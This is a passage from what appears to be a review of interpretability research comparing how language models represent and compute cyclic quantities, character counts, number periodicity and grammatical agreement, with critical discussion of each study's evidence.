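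In Qwen2.5-7B, seven sequences passed the checks, meaning that the model answered well enough and its activations lay on a circle that also appeared with new prompt wordings. For each sequence, the researchers then searched one layer for the smallest set of neurons that could recover 80% of that layer's contribution to the answer. Only three of the seven sets stayed above 80% on new wordings, so the circuits are somewhat unreliable. The median overlap between the sets for two sequences, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either, was 0.122.

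To test a transplant from weekdays to months, the researchers ran the model on a question about months and set the weekday neurons to zero at the last token. They then replaced the zeros with the same neurons' activations from a question about weekdays, the donor. The donor's starting day had to be at about the same point in the week as the starting month was in the year. For example, April is a quarter of the way through the year, counting January as zero, so its closest match in a week that starts on Monday is Wednesday. The researchers then calculated the *restoration*, the share of the damage from zeroing the neurons that the transplant repairs, in the same way as the sufficiency score described earlier. They measured the damage and repair by the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer.

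The important control was a donor with the wrong operation. For "one month after April", the matched donor is one day after Wednesday, and the wrong donor is two days before Wednesday. Across 42 pairs of source and target sequences, matched donors restored 0.651 more than wrong ones (95% confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838). Both donors came from the same neurons and the same circle, so sharing a circular representation was not enough to explain the difference.

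That difference is large, but it does not show that the neurons perform a rotation. Desai and Pendharkar also tried donors from the opposite side of the cycle and random sets of neurons. Matched donors outperformed all three controls by an average of 0.252. If this average and the 0.651 cover the same comparisons, the matched donors outperformed the two additional controls by only about 0.05 on average, since (0.651 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 3 is about 0.25. The starting point may therefore have mattered little. The transplanted activations may mostly carry the size and direction of the shift, while other parts of the model compute the answer. The wrong-donor control is also coarse, because the wrong donor moved two steps back for three of the four possible shifts.

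The researchers also tried a finer description, fitting a formula for how each circuit moves points around its circle and calculating how similar the formulas for two sequences were. This similarity barely predicted how well transplants worked, with a rank correlation of 0.031 over 161 comparisons. The circular plane may have missed part of the computation, or the fits may have been too noisy.

### Few shared neurons in Qwen, many in Llama

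An overlap of 0.122 seems to conflict with Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama-3.1-8B uses one set of 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The studies used different models, but they also selected neurons differently. Feucht and colleagues selected every neuron that writes mainly to the answer subspace for plain sums, while Desai and Pendharkar ran a separate search for each sequence and kept the smallest set that passed.

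Separate searches for small sets can miss neurons that two tasks share. If both tasks use the same 100 interchangeable neurons and each search keeps 22 at random, the two sets will have on average 4.8 neurons in common out of 39.2 in total, an overlap of 0.12. The low overlap in Qwen is therefore compatible with either a shared adder or separate mechanisms.

The questions also differed. Feucht and colleagues used offsets of up to 24 months, which require the model to add large numbers. Moving one or two steps may need no addition, because a model could have learned which month follows April. Desai and Pendharkar also tested an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, but only ten comparisons met their criteria, too few for the main analysis. They had searched layer 14 of that model, while Feucht and colleagues' neurons are in layer 18.

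The biggest difference is that the Qwen transplants can't show which operation the model uses. When Feucht and colleagues moved the result of a question about months into a plain sum, they got 14, a number that only one of the candidate operations would produce. In Qwen, a donor with the right shift would help restore the score whether the model used a rotation, a sum or a memorised list of next items. Distinguishing these would require longer shifts and a target task that shows the intermediate result.

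## Whether a reduction found in one model holds in others

A reduction found in one model holds in another only if both perform the same operation. Researchers have tested this less often than whether two models behave alike or represent the relevant quantities in the same way. Models that are alike in one of these respects may differ in another. For example, two models might break lines equally well although only one stores the character count on a curve, and two models that store the count on the same curve might compare it with the line width in different ways.

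### Line breaking in open models

In February 2026, researchers at T-Tech repeated parts of the line-breaking study on models with public parameters. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and recorded how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where a line should end. They also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the character count, averaged the activations for each count, and computed the principal components of those averages.

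| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe fit (R²) | Layer of best fit | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% (whole family) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
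| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (whole family) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |

Model size alone does not explain the accuracy. GPT-2 XL reached only 19.7%, while Pythia-410m reached 63.8% with about a quarter as many parameters. T-Tech suspect that the training text matters more. This is plausible, because Pythia's training text includes source code, emails and court opinions, which often have fixed line widths. However, T-Tech did not test this by training models on different texts. Their measure covers only the places where a line should end, so it doesn't count line breaks made too early.

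The count appears later in these models than in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues got an almost perfect fit after layer 1. None of the open models had its best fit in the first two layers. Comparing layer numbers is only a rough way to compare models, since they differ in depth. Layer 11 is only about a quarter of the way through Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers.

Models with better probe fits were not reliably better at breaking lines. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicted newlines far more accurately. Gemma-3-4B had a weak fit, yet every Gemma 3 model T-Tech tested got at least 63.9% of newlines right. A linear probe may miss a count that lies on a strongly bent curve.

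For three of the models, T-Tech could also look for count features in published dictionaries. They ranked features by how much their average strength varied along the line. The top 20 had peaks spread over almost the whole line, as in Haiku. T-Tech then projected the curve of average activations onto the space spanned by the features they had selected. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the projection nearly matched the original curve in the first five components, while in GPT-2 the gaps were larger. This is a weaker test than the one on Haiku, where Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the curve from the features' actual strengths, because a projection can combine the directions in any proportion, even ones the features never produce.

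### A period of about 155 characters

T-Tech plotted the average for each character count on the first two principal components and measured its angle around the centre. A straight line fitted to these angles gives one full turn about every 155 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The three models may share a mechanism, but the agreement could also come from the data, where the only line length is 150 characters.

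The analysis itself could produce such a number. The principal components of a smooth sequence with two ends often look like waves stretched to fit the sequence. Suppose the first component rises from −1 to 1 over one line, which is half a wave, and the second goes from −1 up to 1 and back, which is a full wave. The point plotted by the two components then moves from (−1, −1) through (0, 1) to (1, −1), a turn of 270°, whether the line has 80 characters or 150. T-Tech's average turn per character, multiplied by the 149 steps in a line, is between 262° and 289° in the four models they measured. Rewrapping the text at 80 and 200 characters would test this. The period should change with the line length if it comes from the data, and stay near 155 if it belongs to the model.

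Using only one line width also makes it unclear whether the curve represents the character count or the number of characters remaining, since each determines the other. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by using many widths.

### Changing the count in Llama

T-Tech describe their probes as correlational and did not intervene on any model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* partly addresses this gap with ablation experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found the count most clearly in layer 5, as T-Tech had, on a helix-like curve in three dimensions. Ablating those dimensions sharply increased Llama's line-breaking error at every width they tested, while ablating three random dimensions had little or no effect.

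The researchers then trained a small addition to the model to pull its activations towards an ideal helix, without training it on newlines. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on newlines. Most of this improvement must have come from other changes that the training caused, because patching the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The ablation is therefore better evidence than this experiment that Llama uses the curve.

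### Whether the heads match the two curves

Neither study examined how attention heads compare the count with the line width, so neither tested whether the rotation found in Haiku also occurs in open models. The closest test used a different task. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". They found three heads in layer 18 that read the target length from the prompt. Each head's output is largest at a different stage of the sentence, and their combined output is largest just before the end.

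The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third for it to continue. The model predicted that the third string would be as long as the others. When the researchers replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from the closing marks of shorter strings, the model predicted that the third would end close to the shorter length.

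To see how the heads make the comparison, the researchers computed each head's queries at successive positions in the third string and its keys for strings of different lengths. Both sets lay on curves, and each query was most similar to the key for the string whose length matched the query's position. This alignment resembles the one Gurnee and colleagues found in Haiku, and is the best evidence so far that the operation carries over to another model. However, Haiku's heads respond most strongly some characters before the edge, whereas Llama's queries and keys match best at the target length itself.

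The patching shows that the stored length affects the output, but the evidence for the comparison comes from measured similarities. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study and knew what pattern to look for. That helps to find a mechanism, but a search by another group for rival mechanisms would be more convincing.

Models can represent a quantity equally well and still process it differently. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, compared Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on quantities such as the indentation of Python code. Probes identified the indentation level with 94–95% accuracy in all three. The researchers then measured how far each head's query matrix rearranges the average activations:

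twist = 1 − correlation between the distances before and after the matrix

The largest twist for indentation was 0.803 in Qwen, compared with 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models. In Qwen, the heads that twisted most kept the indentation levels in order. For number size, Qwen's heads also had high twist scores but largely scrambled the order.

However, this score doesn't test for the rotation, because a pure rotation leaves every distance unchanged and so has zero twist. Bassi and Tomar also looked only at queries, while the line-breaking comparison depends on how queries match keys. Their ablations measured whether a probe could still recover the quantity, not whether the model's output changed. The study is a good reason not to infer a shared operation from similar probe scores, but it doesn't identify the operation in any of the models.

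### Why different models represent numbers alike

In *Convergent Evolution* (April 2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 repeat at each possible period. They found spikes, which mark strong repetition, at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3, several models that are not transformers, and word embeddings from the 2010s. The spikes also appear in a count of how often each number occurs in text.

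A spike does not mean that a model can use the pattern. Suppose a model stores each number from 0 to 9 as a single value:

value = remainder after dividing by 2 + B × (number of whole 2s)

With B = 0.01, even numbers have values from 0 to 0.04 and odd numbers from 1 to 1.04, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. With B = 1, even numbers have the values 0 to 4 and odd numbers 1 to 5, and no threshold classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly. The spike at period 2 is the same size in both cases because it depends only on the difference between the odd and even averages, which is 1 in both.

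Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could find a number's remainder, scoring the probes on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. For remainders after division by 10, the probe scored 85 on a transformer trained on ordinary text. An LSTM (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) trained on the same text had a larger spike at period 10, but the probe did no better than guessing on it.

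The useful structure depends on context. When the researchers swapped the numbers in one passage for those in another, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29. When they replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to how common each number is, the score fell to chance, but the spikes remained after both changes.

In models trained only on addition, tokenisation determined whether the periodic structure developed. Fu and colleagues first used numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. To add 1,734 and 2,589, a model has to add 734 and 589, write 323, and carry 1. Each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000, and 1,000 is divisible by 2, 5 and 10. These models developed the periodic structure under both training algorithms the researchers tried, and the probes were nearly perfect.

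They then used sums of at most 999, so that every number was a single token and no answer wrapped around. The structure varied with the training algorithm and the random seed, and the probes' accuracy stayed near chance. One model never learned to add unfamiliar pairs of numbers. Probes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 worked well when the model was trained in base 15, but the probes failed in base 16.

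An ordinary language model with single-token numbers may still learn the structure from text. Fu and colleagues tested existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters and found that probes could identify a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. This makes it likely that other models contain the circles used in the addition example. But the probes read only the vectors that a model looks up for each number, so the result doesn't show that these models use the circles to add.

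### Geometry that comes from the text

If a plain count of numbers already contains the periods, models may share them because they learn from similar text. As described earlier, Karkada and colleagues explained the arrangement of months in this way, as a sum of waves around the year. If the association between two months fades at a steady rate as they get further apart, the wave that goes round n times has a height proportional to

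1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²)

where a larger σ means that the association fades more slowly. With σ = 1, the second wave is about half as high as the first. The result is mostly a circle, with smaller ripples.

When Karkada and colleagues removed from the training text every sentence that named two months, word embeddings of moderate size still arranged the months in a circle. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. If "snow" often occurs near both "January" and "February", the two months end up close together even if they never appear in the same sentence.

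These results make shared geometry weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, since two models trained on similar text should both represent the months in a circle, whether or not they use it in the same way.

### Comparing transformers with other designs

A *state space model*, such as Mamba, compresses earlier text into a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer's attention heads can use individual earlier tokens directly. Fu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same text. On remainders after division by 10, Mamba-2 scored 80 and the transformer 72 with one training algorithm, but Mamba-2 scored 77 and the transformer 85 with another. Very different designs can therefore learn similar number representations, and the training algorithm can change which design scores higher.

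Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, made a much broader claim. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Mamba-130m, used a published one for Pythia-70m, and ran both models on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, they looked for the Pythia feature with the highest overlap:

overlap = tokens on which both are active / tokens on which either is active

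They called a pair aligned if its overlap was above 0.35, and reported that 99.98% of Mamba features were aligned.

The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The highest overlap for any pair was only 0.41, and the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the range of scores. If two features are each active on 100 tokens, an overlap of 0.41 means they share about 58. Unrelated features can reach similar scores if they are active often enough. For example, a Pythia feature that is active on every token has an overlap of 0.38 with any Mamba feature active on 38% of tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they had no baseline of random pairs. The Pythia dictionary was also more than twice as large as the Mamba one, which gave each Mamba feature more chances of a match. Two dictionaries for the same model often share less than half their features, so near-total agreement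 between two different models should raise suspicion.

### Grammatical agreement

In "the men in the park are", the verb has to agree with "men", not "park". In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to trace this behaviour in Pythia-70m. They found features for plural nouns, for plural subjects, and for producing a plural verb. When they removed these features from a plural subject, the model used a singular verb. When they added them to a singular subject, it used a plural verb.

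Singular features had less influence than plural features. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model mainly marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. This account is close to a reduction because it uses one variable and a simple rule, rather than singular and plural features that compete on equal terms. Solinsky and Pakhomov report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Few other feature-level accounts are supported by interventions in three models.

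Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied agreement in 29 languages, using six models from five families. They gave each model prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", changed the pronoun, and patched one attention head at a time to see which heads restored the original verb form. This produced a map of the important heads for each language, and they calculated how strongly the maps for two languages correlated within the same model.

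Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, which differed more from the maps of languages whose verbs stay the same. English falls between the two groups, because a verb like "speak" changes only with subjects like "he" or "she". Its maps were closer to the first group's when the prompts involved that change.

Gidi and colleagues compared languages within each model and then checked whether the same pattern appeared in the others. They did not compare heads between models because head 5 in one model has no natural counterpart in another. The pattern that carries over is that languages requiring the same grammatical step tend to use the same heads within a model, though different models could still perform that step in different ways. The study also left out MLPs, used artificial prompts, and kept only cases in which the model chose the right form.

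### Which models researchers have tested

None of these studies tests a formula on a model released in 2026. The table gives the newest model for each finding.

| Finding | Models | Newest model's release |
|---|---|---|
| The character-count subspace affects line breaks | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 |
| Heads align a curve of positions with a curve of lengths | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2024 |
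| The model finds months by ordinary addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 |
| Plural features determine the verb | Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 |
| The character count lies on a curve (no intervention) | Models up to Gemma 3 and Qwen3 | 2025 |
| Number vectors have periods of 2, 5 and 10 (no intervention) | Models up to Llama 4, GPT-OSS and Kimi-Linear | 2025 |

The most complete reduction, the rotation that adds numbers modulo 113, comes from a one-layer network trained only for that task. Tigges and colleagues examined a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but described its neurons without proposing a formula for a behaviour.

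Researchers have preferred older models partly because dictionaries are more available for them. T-Tech compared features with the curve only in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and Bassi and Tomar had no published dictionary for Qwen3-4B. With Gemma Scope 2, researchers can now make the feature comparison in Gemma 3. Testing the rotation doesn't require a dictionary, so they could do it on any model with public parameters.
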